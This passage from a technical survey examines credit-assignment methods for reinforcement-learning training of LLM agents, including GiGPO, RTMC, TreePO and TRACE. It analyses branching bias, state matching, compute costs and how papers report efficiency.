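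TriGRPO also keeps branch results out of the credit for the shared prefix. When Zhao and colleagues added the average branch result to the prefix's credit, success on ALFWorld fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. Randomly reassigning those averages among prefixes gave 87.5%, so the true averages were hardly more useful than shuffled ones in this experiment.

#### Selecting branches by their results

Selecting which branches to keep can bias a value estimate even when the policy generates every step, as it does in BranPO. BranPO keeps only branches whose result differs from the original rollout's. With pass/fail grading, it therefore estimates the value of any prefix with such a branch at 0.5, whatever the true value. On a hard task, BranPO makes up to six attempts to find a success after a failed rollout. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, it finds one 47% of the time and estimates the prefix's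 value at 0.5 when the true value is about 0.10.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the prefix average is unbiased if it includes every sampled branch, but acknowledge that keeping only the contrasting branches generally biases it. They defend this filter on the grounds that it makes updates less variable. One remedy would be to train on the contrasting suffixes but estimate the prefix's value from a fixed number of continuations, including those that have the same outcome as the original. BranPO already generates many of these continuations, so this would add little sampling beyond the runs it now skips by stopping early.

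Choosing where to branch after seeing a failure causes a related error. Suppose no step in a session changes the chance of success, so every state has a value of 0.50. A rollout that fails does so by chance, and its steps are no worse than the alternatives. Yet new continuations from one of its states will succeed half the time, which looks like an improvement over the original result of 0. The remedy is the same as for other steps selected for an extreme result, which is to run fresh continuations after both the original step and its alternatives.

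## Using states that separate rollouts happen to share

Separate rollouts for the same task sometimes reach the same state and then take different steps, which makes that state a branch point. Comparing the results of these rollouts gives an estimate of each step's credit with no extra sampling. The quality of the estimate depends on how often rollouts overlap and on what counts as the same state.

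### Prefix-to-Tree: matching every token

The strictest rule requires identical text. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, apply it to written answers. Their procedure, Prefix-to-Tree, arranges the sampled responses to a prompt in a tree that splits wherever responses first differ. As in the deliberately sampled trees, a prefix's value V is the mean result of the responses below it. Their training method, TEMPO, adds the change in value across each token to the ordinary GRPO score:

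score of token t in response i = [Rᵢ − group mean + V(after t) − V(before t)] / standard deviation

The change in value is zero except where responses split. Suppose responses A and B share one opening, C and D share another, and only A is right. The group mean is 0.25, and the two openings have values of 0.50 and 0. Before dividing by the standard deviation, most of B's tokens score −0.25, which is B's reward of 0 minus the group mean. The first token of the opening B shares with A raises the value by 0.25, so it scores 0. The token where B departs from A lowers the value by 0.50, so it scores −0.75.

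After that split, B is the only response with its prefix, so the prefix's value is B's final result. The first token that differs is therefore assigned all the remaining blame, even if B's mistake comes hundreds of tokens later. A tree built from finished responses has no information about where the mistake is, though continuations sampled from later states could locate it.

Tran and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with six responses per question. On MATH, TEMPO scored 87.0% with the 1.7B model and 91.0% with the 4B model, compared with 82.4% and 87.6% for GRPO. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, TEMPO scored about 3 points higher than GRPO with both models. However, when they varied the group size from three to nine responses, TEMPO's lead on MATH with the 1.7B model was only 0.5 to 2 points. TEMPO also helped least on questions whose responses diverged immediately.

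### GiGPO: matching the current observation

Two agent sessions rarely have the same conversation for long, but they often return to the same place. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeated visits in a method called GiGPO:

1. The policy runs eight rollouts of a task from the same starting state, and each rollout gets its usual GRPO score.
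2. The algorithm looks up every environment state in a hash table and groups all the steps taken from the same state. These repeated states are called anchor states.
3. Each step gets its discounted return, which is the sum of later rewards, with each reward multiplied by 0.95 for every turn of delay.
4. The step's advantage is its return minus the mean return of its group. One version also divides by the group's standard deviation.
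5. The final score adds the two levels together, with ω = 1:

score = whole-rollout advantage + ω × step advantage

For example, suppose a shopping agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it on turn 4. Another agent clicks "next page" from the same results page and eventually fails. If success earns a reward of 1, the clicks on the wrong item, the right item and "next page" have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0, and step advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60.

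The order is sensible, but the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered, and it scores lower than the right item only because of the discount. The group also contains just two independent outcomes, since two of its three returns come from the same purchase. Such repetition was common early in training on ALFWorld. By the tenth update, 5.6% of groups had at least 50 visits, which eight rollouts can produce only by returning to the same state repeatedly.

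The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without dividing | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

GiGPO's own calculations took 0.54 seconds of a training iteration that lasted about 363 seconds. When another group reran both methods with the 1.5B model, GiGPO reached 85.5% on ALFWorld and GRPO reached 75.8% (*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). That lead of about 10 points is smaller than the 13 to 14 points originally reported, but still large. If no state repeats, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

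### Same files, different histories

Suppose two coding sessions have changed a function's arguments in the same way, so their files are identical. In session A, the agent has already searched for the code that calls the function, and the list of callers is in its conversation. In session B, the agent hasn't searched. The chance of success is 0.60 in A and 0.15 in B.

Agent A now rereads the bug report, which changes nothing. Agent B runs the full test suite, which reveals the broken calls and raises its chance of success to 0.30. If an experimenter merges the two states because the files match, the average value after the next step is 0.45:

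| Step | True credit | Average credit after merging |
|---|---|---|
| A rereads the bug report | 0 | +0.15 |
| B runs the full test suite | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Merging the states gives the useful step negative credit. More sessions of both kinds would only make this wrong estimate more precise, because the agents' histories affect both which step they choose and how likely they are to succeed. This breaks the condition for logged data described earlier, that the choice of step must be unrelated to how each step would have turned out. If the experimenter keeps the states separate, each has only one sample, so there is nothing to compare it with.

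The damage to training can be smaller than the example suggests. In sessions like A, the merged average raises the score of every possible next step by the same amount. An error that doesn't depend on the chosen step cancels out of the average update, as in VinePPO, so mixing histories mainly makes GiGPO's updates noisier. The cancellation is inexact because GiGPO divides by the standard deviation and counts repeated visits. The error doesn't cancel when a method directly ranks B's step above A's, or averages the results of the same step across different histories.

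#### How much a stricter match costs

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how many steps still have a match when the preceding states must also match. They used the 1.5B model, and the ranges come from two settings of the agent's memory.

| Environment | Current state only | Current and two earlier states | Current and four earlier states |
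|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 97% | 52–54% | 19% |
| WebShop | 90–92% | 40–44% | 9% |

Training only on steps with fully matching histories failed. HGPO instead groups steps several times, each time requiring more of their earlier states to match. It calculates a step's advantage within each group and averages the results, giving stricter groups more weight. With two earlier states, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from the loosest group to the strictest.

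With the 1.5B model, HGPO beat GiGPO by 1.6 to 2.6 points on ALFWorld and by about 5 on WebShop. With the 7B model, the gains were 0.3 to 2.2 points. When He and colleagues removed the history-based groups from HGPO, success on ALFWorld fell by 1.9 or 3.7 points, depending on the memory setting. On WebShop it fell by 3.4 points in one setting and rose by 1.7 in the other. Comparing steps with different histories therefore seems to do some harm, but the harm is much smaller than GiGPO's gain over GRPO from comparing steps.

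Rollouts with matching histories can still differ. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe two visits to the same ALFWorld countertop, both with empty hands, but the agent had already found and moved the target object before one of them. Their method, MCGPO, also requires the agents to have made the same progress on the task, as measured by hand-written rules. It compares two actions only if the other half of the rollouts includes results for both.

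MCGPO raised average success by 0.5 to 1.5 points with Qwen2.5 models over a baseline that merges rollouts into a graph of states. On WebShop with newer Qwen3 models, the gains were 4.0 and 5.2 points. The WebShop rules use details from the task's scorer, such as which product attributes match, so they would be harder to write for a task without one.

### RTMC: summarising a coding session

In software tasks, neither the conversation nor the latest observation makes a good key. Two agents may read the same files in a different order, or use different commands to do the same thing. Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *RTMC*, therefore replace each state with a short signature. It lists what the agent has done to each file:

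- which blocks of 100 lines it has viewed
- a four-character hash of each edit
- whether it has searched or created the file

The signature also records how many tests pass and fail and how many times the agent has used a "think" tool. Actions get signatures too, so opening a file with the editor counts as the same action as printing it with a shell command.

RTMC (Rollout-Tree Monte Carlo) merges rollouts wherever their signatures match. It averages the discounted returns of all rollouts that took action a in state s to get Q̂(s, a), and averages all returns from s to get V̂(s). The step's advantage is Q̂ − V̂. Unlike GiGPO, it pools the returns of rollouts that took the same action, which reduces noise if the states are equivalent.

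Wang and colleagues call these estimates unbiased, but that is true only if the signature captures everything that affects success. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and the order of events. As described, the signature is the same for an agent that edited a file and then passed a test as for one that passed the test and then made the same edit. Only the first agent has evidence that its edit works. The two coding sessions in the worked example would have different signatures if A's agent opened or searched other files, but not if it learned about the calls from an error message that B's agent never saw.

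#### Most states still have one visit

With eight rollouts per problem, most signatures occur only once. Q̂ and V̂ are then equal, and the advantage is zero. To avoid this, RTMC blends V̂ with the group's success rate m, as if it had seen two more results:

V̂′(s) = [n × V̂(s) + 2m] / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of visits. For a state with one visit and result R, leaving aside discounting and step rewards, the advantage becomes:

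R − (R + 2m)/3 = (2/3) × (R − m)

This is two-thirds of the undivided GRPO score. The blending restores a training signal at these states, but the signal contains no information about the particular step.

Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model on about 8,100 software tasks and tested it on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The step rewards in the table include a small bonus for testing the code after an edit.

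| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| GRPO with step rewards | 50.4% |
| RTMC with step rewards | 52.2% |
| RTMC with step rewards, without blending | 49.7% |

RTMC scored 3.2 points higher than GRPO and 1.8 points, or nine problems, higher than GRPO with the same step rewards, which is a fairer comparison. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each method, with one model and one benchmark. Without blending, RTMC did worse than GRPO with step rewards, probably because it gave most steps no credit.

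On one problem with four successful and four failed rollouts, the tree seldom changed the direction of credit. In successful rollouts, RTMC penalised 15% of the steps that GRPO with step rewards had reinforced. In failed rollouts, it reinforced only 3% of the steps that this baseline had penalised, four in total.

### Compared with a restored branch

Sibling branches start from copies of one checkpoint, but with separate rollouts the algorithm has to compare a few visible features to determine whether two states are the same.

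| Method | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-to-Tree | Every token so far | Nothing, if the task involves only text |
| GiGPO | The current environment state, as observed | The conversation, hidden parts of the environment, turns left |
| HGPO | The current state and some earlier ones | Anything before those states, turns left |
| RTMC | Files viewed, edits made and test counts | Reasoning, order of events, turns left |
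| Restored checkpoint | The saved conversation and environment | Whatever the checkpoint failed to save |

Observations can match for trivial reasons. *PGPO* (2026) matches states by the exact text of the current observation, although the agent's prompt also includes its recent history. ALFWorld responds to an invalid action with "Nothing happens," so PGPO treats two agents in different parts of the house as being in the same state if both have just taken an invalid action. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches states in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, by the text that the agent's code returns, so unrelated programs that produce the same error message can also match.

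The experimenter also cannot choose where rollouts overlap, test a step that none of them took, or add samples at an interesting state. Eight rollouts that each visit a state once give only eight results, which is usually too few to show which step ruined a particular session.

#### Where rollouts overlap

Overlap is common in small simulated worlds, where the agent moves among a fixed set of rooms or pages. GiGPO also raised a vision-language model's success rate in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to as much as 81.0% on a six-by-six grid, compared with 67.1% for GRPO. But frequent overlap doesn't guarantee useful comparisons. Late in ALFWorld training, most groups had six to eight visits because all eight rollouts were behaving alike, and when rollouts take the same step, there is no alternative to compare it with.

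Estimates of overlap vary even for the same environment. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports that 30% to 36% of ALFWorld steps have no match, while He and colleagues measured 3%. The higher figure may be a share of groups instead of steps, since Feng and colleagues found that just under 35% of groups had only one visit. Those groups make up a smaller share of steps because each contains only one step.

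Exact matches are rare in long, open-ended tasks because agents can make equivalent progress with different code and commands. Researchers have tried looser matching rules for these tasks. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* weights comparisons by how similar two states are, and *SCAD* (2026) groups subtasks whose descriptions have similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a customer-service agent writes a short record of the situation before each action, and the algorithm matches parts of that record. The record can be wrong as long as the agent makes the same mistake in comparable situations.

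Looser rules produce more matches, but they also group together more states with different values. An experimenter could check a rule by restoring several states that match under it, running continuations from each, and comparing their success rates. This takes extra compute only for the sampled states, and it would show whether comparisons between the other matched states, which need no extra rollouts, are worth using.

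## What branching costs and what the same compute buys otherwise

Deliberate branching needs extra runs, unlike using rollouts that already overlap by chance. For a long session, those runs can take far more compute than the session itself. An experimenter could instead use that compute for more rollouts, more tasks or a step-scoring method that needs less compute.

### The cost of one 50-turn session

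Each continuation needs a restored environment, a reading of the prefix, the remaining turns and a grade, and each branch point needs a stored checkpoint. With K continuations per branch point, the extra cost is:

extra cost = checkpoint storage + K × Σ [restore + read prefix + turns left × (model call + tool call) + grade]

The sum runs over the branch points. The turns are usually the largest part. Suppose a session has 50 turns, and an experimenter runs eight continuations from each of the 49 boundaries between turns. If every continuation ends at turn 50, the first boundary leaves 49 turns to run, the second leaves 48, and so on:

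8 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 8 × 1,225 = 9,800 turns

That is as many turns as 196 fresh rollouts. For a session of T turns, branching uses as many turns as K(T − 1)/2 fresh rollouts, so a 100-turn session would use as many as 396 rollouts, each twice as long.

Three evenly spaced branch points, after turns 12, 25 and 38, need only 8 × (38 + 25 + 12) = 600 turns, the equivalent of 12 fresh rollouts. They divide the session into four segments, which is enough to find the segment where the chance of success fell, but not the turn responsible.

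The other costs depend on the software:

- **Reading prefixes.** At 2,000 tokens per turn, close to the average in the SWE-bench set-up mentioned earlier, the 9,800 turns contain 19.6 million tokens. Reading the prefix separately for each continuation adds another 19.6 million, because the prefixes are as long on average as the continuations. Reading is faster than writing, since a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel.
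- **Restoring the environment.** The experiment needs 392 restores. At the 14.2 seconds that Dong and colleagues measured for copying files and replaying actions, this takes 93 minutes of machine time. At E2B's 0.4 seconds, it takes less than three.
- **Storing checkpoints.** A full snapshot at each boundary saves the session's process memory 49 times. If each turn changes 12% of that memory, as in Dong and colleagues' coding sessions, saving only the changes takes about as much space as seven full copies.
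- **Grading.** The verifier grades 392 results, compared with 196 for the same number of turns in fresh rollouts. With a two-minute test suite, that is 13 hours of machine time instead of 6.5.

Zhang notes that resetting an agent's environment can take seconds to minutes, while a reasoning task needs only a new prompt. A method that is fast enough for mathematics may therefore be too slow for agents, even if it uses the same number of tokens.

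### What a shared prefix saves

The calculation above compares branching with running nothing extra. Branching looks cheaper when the alternative is K complete rollouts. If generating a prefix costs C_p and a continuation costs C_c, then:

- K separate rollouts cost K(C_p + C_c).
- K branches from one prefix cost C_p + K × C_c.

Branching K continuations from one shared prefix, instead of running K separate rollouts, saves (K − 1) × C_p, where C_p is the compute used to generate the prefix. With a 40-turn prefix, 10-turn continuations and K = 8, branching takes 120 turns instead of 400. If the prefix comes from a rollout that the experimenter already has, branching adds only 80 turns. Zhao and colleagues give this formula in their paper on TriGRPO and call the saving idealized. The formula leaves out restoring the prefix, grading, and the memory needed to keep the prefix available.

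Branching saves less when the branch point is earlier. With a 10-turn prefix and 40-turn continuations, branching takes 330 turns, only 18% fewer than separate rollouts. In the 50-turn session, branching at the first 25 boundaries accounts for 76% of the 9,800 turns.

The compute needed to measure one step precisely also depends on how many turns remain. As calculated earlier, detecting a difference of 0.10 between two success rates near 0.5 takes about 390 continuations on each side. Comparing two alternatives would take 39,000 turns at the opening turn and 7,800 with ten turns left. Branching at the opening turn saves no compute, because a continuation from the prompt is a complete rollout.

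The branches share one prefix, so the compute saved by generating it once is useful only if the experimenter wants to learn about the state at the branch point or the steps after it.

### Cache reuse and TreePO

Branching saves computation because the model generates the shared prefix only once. The inference engine can also avoid reprocessing the prefix for each branch by letting all the branches share one copy of its key-value cache. Each branch then stores cache entries only for its own new tokens.

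Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *TreePO*, organised the generation of mathematical solutions around this kind of reuse. TreePO writes solutions in segments of fixed maximum length, such as 512 tokens, instead of writing each solution from start to finish:

1. The policy writes one segment for every unfinished path.
2. Paths that have reached an answer leave the queue, as do paths that have begun to repeat themselves.
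3. The remaining paths fork. Finished paths pass their share of the branches to those still running, which keeps the batch full.
4. If every path has ended and the question still has fewer than 16 solutions, TreePO returns to a random segment boundary in a finished solution and continues from there.

Short segments allow more branching but require the engine to prepare the prefix again more often, while long segments share less. In tests with 7,000 tokens per solution, tokens processed per second peaked at 14 segments for one model and 28 for another.

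Generating solutions this way produced about 40% more solutions per second on average. That reduces the time per solution by about 29%, although the paper's abstract describes the same result as a reduction in compute of up to 40%. The gain depends on how much the solutions have in common. Two instruction-tuned models reached about twice the ordinary speed with many solutions per question. With a base model, speed peaked at about 16 solutions per question and then fell, because the paths diverged and their separate caches used up memory.

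The table shows results for one trained 7-billion-parameter model that answers each benchmark question by majority vote over 16 solutions. The GPU-hours are for generating these answers, not for training.

| Sampling | Accuracy | GPU-hours | Reduction in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate solutions | 58.21% | 6.40 | |
| Tree, branching factor 8 | 58.06% | 5.05 | 21% |
| Tree, branching factor 4 | 57.26% | 4.56 | 29% |
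| Tree, branching factor 2 | 54.67% | 3.65 | 43% |

A 2026 conference poster by the same group, *TreePO Enhancing Policy Efficacy and Inference Efficiency with Tree Modeling*, claims equal accuracy with up to 43% fewer GPU-hours. Its results contradict this, since accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points when the saving was 43%. The saving at nearly equal accuracy was 21%. With a second trained model, a branching factor of 4 saved 17% and raised accuracy from 56.88% to 57.50%.

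Replacing GRPO's separate solutions with tree sampling during training raised accuracy from 46.63% to 54.61%, with 16 solutions per question in both cases. But training with trees converged more slowly. Even if each training step uses less compute, the full run may not, because the policy may need more steps.

Agents can't benefit from cache reuse as easily, because while a tool runs, the engine may delete the waiting branch's cache to make room for other work. The model then has to process the whole conversation again when the result arrives. Cache reuse also doesn't shorten the tool call itself.

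### Waiting for tools and long branches

Counting turns or tokens leaves out the time machines spend waiting. Suppose eight continuations start together on eight reserved machines. Seven finish in 4 minutes, and the eighth takes 20 because it keeps running a slow test suite. If training cannot begin until all eight have finished, the machines are busy for only 48 of the 160 reserved machine-minutes, or 30%.

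Late branching reduces this problem, since short continuations have less room to differ in length, but it can add another delay. If the experimenter has to see a session's result before choosing a branch point, eight continuations from turn 40 can start only after all 50 turns have finished. The procedure then takes as long as 60 turns, while eight fresh rollouts run in parallel would take as long as 50, even though branching uses 130 turns in total instead of 400. Methods that choose each branch from the results of earlier ones add a similar delay in every round.

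Asynchronous training systems keep the GPUs busy by updating the policy while other rollouts are still running. Zhang points out that the policy may have changed by the time the credit is available. If it has, the step values from branching describe an older policy.

### More rollouts or more tasks

The 9,800 turns could pay for several other things:

| Use of the compute | What it provides |
|---|---|
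| Eight continuations from each of 49 boundaries | The value of 49 states in one session, each with a standard error of up to 0.18 |
| 196 more rollouts of the same task | The task's success rate, with a standard error of up to 0.04, and 196 varied attempts to train on |
| Eight rollouts of each of 24 more tasks | 24 more GRPO groups, using 9,600 turns |
| Eight continuations from three boundaries in each of 16 sessions | A rough location for the gains and losses in 16 sessions, using 9,600 turns |

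Fresh rollouts can also improve credit assignment. Useful steps should appear more often in successful sessions, so part of GRPO's error averages out as rollouts are added. Branching is worth the compute only if it reduces the error more than fresh rollouts would with the same compute.

Zhang found no systematic study of whether compute is better spent on more rollouts or on finer credit. He conjectures that more rollouts may be better for short reasoning tasks and finer credit for long agent tasks, where one grade covers many decisions. However, branching at every turn also takes more compute as sessions get longer, from the equivalent of 196 rollouts for a 50-turn session to 396 for a 100-turn one. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for branching at a few well-chosen points than at every turn.

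Existing comparisons give conflicting results. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, Tree-GRPO did better with a budget of four rollouts than GRPO with sixteen. When Zhao and colleagues trained Tree-GRPO on ALFWorld, it used 24% to 41% more tokens than GRPO to reach its best score, depending on model size. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Tree-GRPO gained about four points from the extra tokens, while TriGRPO gained 21 points and used 16% fewer tokens than GRPO. Zhao and colleagues argue that as the policy gets stronger, random branches increasingly repeat what it would have done anyway.

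These token counts are hard to interpret because they stop at each method's best score. TriGRPO without its comparison with earlier training used 0.249 billion tokens, compared with 0.338 billion for the full method, but its success rate peaked 12 points lower. It stopped improving sooner, so its lower token count doesn't show that it was more efficient. Comparing the tokens each method needs to reach the same success rate would avoid this problem.

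*TRACE* (2026) treats the choice between fresh rollouts and branches as a budgeting problem. It compares its allocation of runs with a random one while keeping the training algorithm fixed. This isolates the effect of the allocation, which most comparisons between complete methods don't do.

### Scoring steps without continuations

A critic, PRM or judge model can score steps by reading the session, without generating continuations. Reading a 50-turn session once takes about 100,000 tokens, compared with 19.6 million for the continuations in the example. However, critics and PRMs need training first, and a judge also has to write its verdicts. Wei and colleagues' command-line experiments suggest that a critic can reduce total GPU time even when its training is included.

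Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, an unrelated method with the same name, score search sessions without training a critic or using a judge. They use the same kind of proxy as TreeHCA, the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, and take it from a frozen copy of the model from before training. If ℓₖ is this average after k tool calls, the remaining gap and the next call's credit are:

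dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

credit = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Suppose a tool call raises ℓ from −1.9 to −0.9. The gap falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so the call's credit is log 2 = 0.69. If the next call raises ℓ to −0.4, the gap halves again and that call also gets 0.69, although the log-probability rose by only half as much. The session's credits add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where T is the number of tool calls, so an agent cannot earn more of this credit by making redundant calls.

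A search often reveals nothing until the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore takes a weighted average of each call's credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. A search with no effect of its own gets a credit of 0.23 if the next call halves the gap and the one after that changes nothing. Training combines this credit with the ordinary GRPO score and gives the last few tool calls an extra share of the final result.

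The scoring doesn't require restoring the environment or generating new text. For a 50-turn session, the frozen model processes between 100,000 and 2.5 million tokens, depending on whether the engine can reuse the cache from one boundary to the next.

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with eight rollouts per question. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks that require long searches.

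| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 34.0 | 38.1 |

TRACE scored 4.5 and 5.6 points higher than GRPO. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, which fits the earlier point that states rarely match exactly in open-ended tasks. The smaller model began making longer searches earlier in training with TRACE than with GRPO, so equal numbers of rollouts may not use equal numbers of tokens or tool calls.

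Tuning the method's settings also takes compute. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4B model scored 35.6 with the chosen settings, 28.9 when each call received credit from too many later calls, and 31.1 when the step credit had too much weight. GRPO scored 30.0. Each result comes from a single training run.

TRACE measures whether the evidence in the conversation makes the answer more predictable to the frozen model. The policy's chance of success also depends on whether the agent will recognise that evidence and how many turns it has left. In the comparisons they report, Tao and colleagues didn't check their scores against sampled continuations. Like TreeHCA's proxy, the score suits tasks with short, known answers rather than software repairs.

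### Stopping runs early

Another way to save compute is to stop a rollout once its result seems clear. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces a predictor, Precog-RM, for this purpose. A frozen text encoder turns each action and each tool result into a vector, and a small transformer combines these into one vector for the session. Precog-RM compares that vector with the average vectors of earlier successful and failed sessions on the same task. The closer the session is to the successful ones, the higher its predicted chance of success.

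Gill and colleagues first tested how well the method predicts results partway through a session. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of sessions on τ²-bench, predicted their results correctly 84% of the time, and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, a test of function calling, it stopped 37% of sessions with 90% accuracy and saved 16% of steps. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the savings but reduced accuracy to 74% on τ²-bench and 77% on BFCLv3. On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical consultations, its predictions were close to chance at every threshold.

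They then used Precog-RM while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on τ²-bench's retail tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. A stopped rollout receives its predicted result as its reward. The comparison examples come from either the current training run or a larger model's earlier attempts at the tasks. The table shows means and standard deviations over three training runs for four of the six configurations.

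| Source of examples | Threshold | Rollouts always completed, per group | Training compute saved | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | | 16 | | 35.0% ± 3.6 |
| Current run | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% ± 2.1 |
| Current run | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% ± 2.8 |
| Larger model | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% ± 3.7 |
| Larger model | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% ± 3.4 |

Only the 10.1% saving came with no drop in the average success rate. The untrained model solved 20.8% of the tasks, so the configuration that saved 47.3% kept 78% of the improvement from training. Gill and colleagues call its performance comparable because it is within one standard deviation of the baseline. But with three runs each, the 3.1-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the results are compatible with no loss or a nine-point loss.

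A wrong prediction has the same effect as a wrong grade from a verifier. If 16% of predictions are wrong, about one in six stopped rollouts pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Completing some rollouts in every group limits this damage but saves less compute. The predictor also needs labelled sessions, so early stopping makes most sense when many training runs can share one predictor.

A 47.3% saving would allow 90% more training with the same compute. The experiment doesn't show whether that would recover the lost points, because every configuration trained for the same 50 batches.

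### Which comparisons support a claim of efficiency

Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. The papers cover many methods besides branching and are not a random sample of the field.

| What Zhang looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with matched numbers of episodes | 40 of 42 |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| Numerical overhead of the credit method | 21 directly, 2 through a proxy |
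| Uncertainty from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No uncertainty reported | 21 |

Nearly all the papers compare methods using the same number of episodes, but fewer than half fully match the model, data and budget. Only ten repeat the training. Most of the evidence is therefore about accuracy for a given number of rollouts, often from one training run, and there is less evidence about how much compute branching takes.

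Researchers can match several different quantities, and each supports a different claim:

| Matched quantity | What can still differ | What a higher score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Tokens, tool calls and unreported continuations | More learning from the same number of counted attempts |
| Tokens | Tool time, waiting, and the share of tokens read or written | More efficient use of the model, if the count covers every branch and every reading of a prefix |
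| Tool calls | Tokens and waiting | Lower cost where tools are the main expense |
| Wall-clock time | The number of machines and how well the software uses them | Faster training on that system, and cheaper training if both methods use the same machines |

Comparing branching with independent rollouts at equal episode counts can favour either method. With 50-turn episodes, eight branches from a shared 40-turn prefix use 120 turns, while eight independent GRPO rollouts use 400. Both count as eight episodes, so the comparison favours GRPO by giving it more compute. VinePPO's matched episode count favours branching because it leaves out the branched continuations.

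An efficiency claim requires either equal performance with less total compute or better performance with the same total compute. The total should include discarded branches, judge calls, restores and grading. VinePPO's timings support such a claim only against PPO, and part of SPROUT's token savings comes from stopping at the first success.

*TreeRPO* (2025) reports 18.1% lower token use than GRPO, and *TreeAdv* (2026) reports a reduction of about 23%, from 15,693 to 12,073 tokens per solution. Both figures describe the length of the trained model's answers. Shorter answers reduce compute whenever someone uses the model, but they don't show that training took less compute. Zhang notes that CARL matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates, but warns that this doesn't imply a similar reduction in rollouts. If generating rollouts takes most of the training time, even a large cut in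 updates may barely shorten training.
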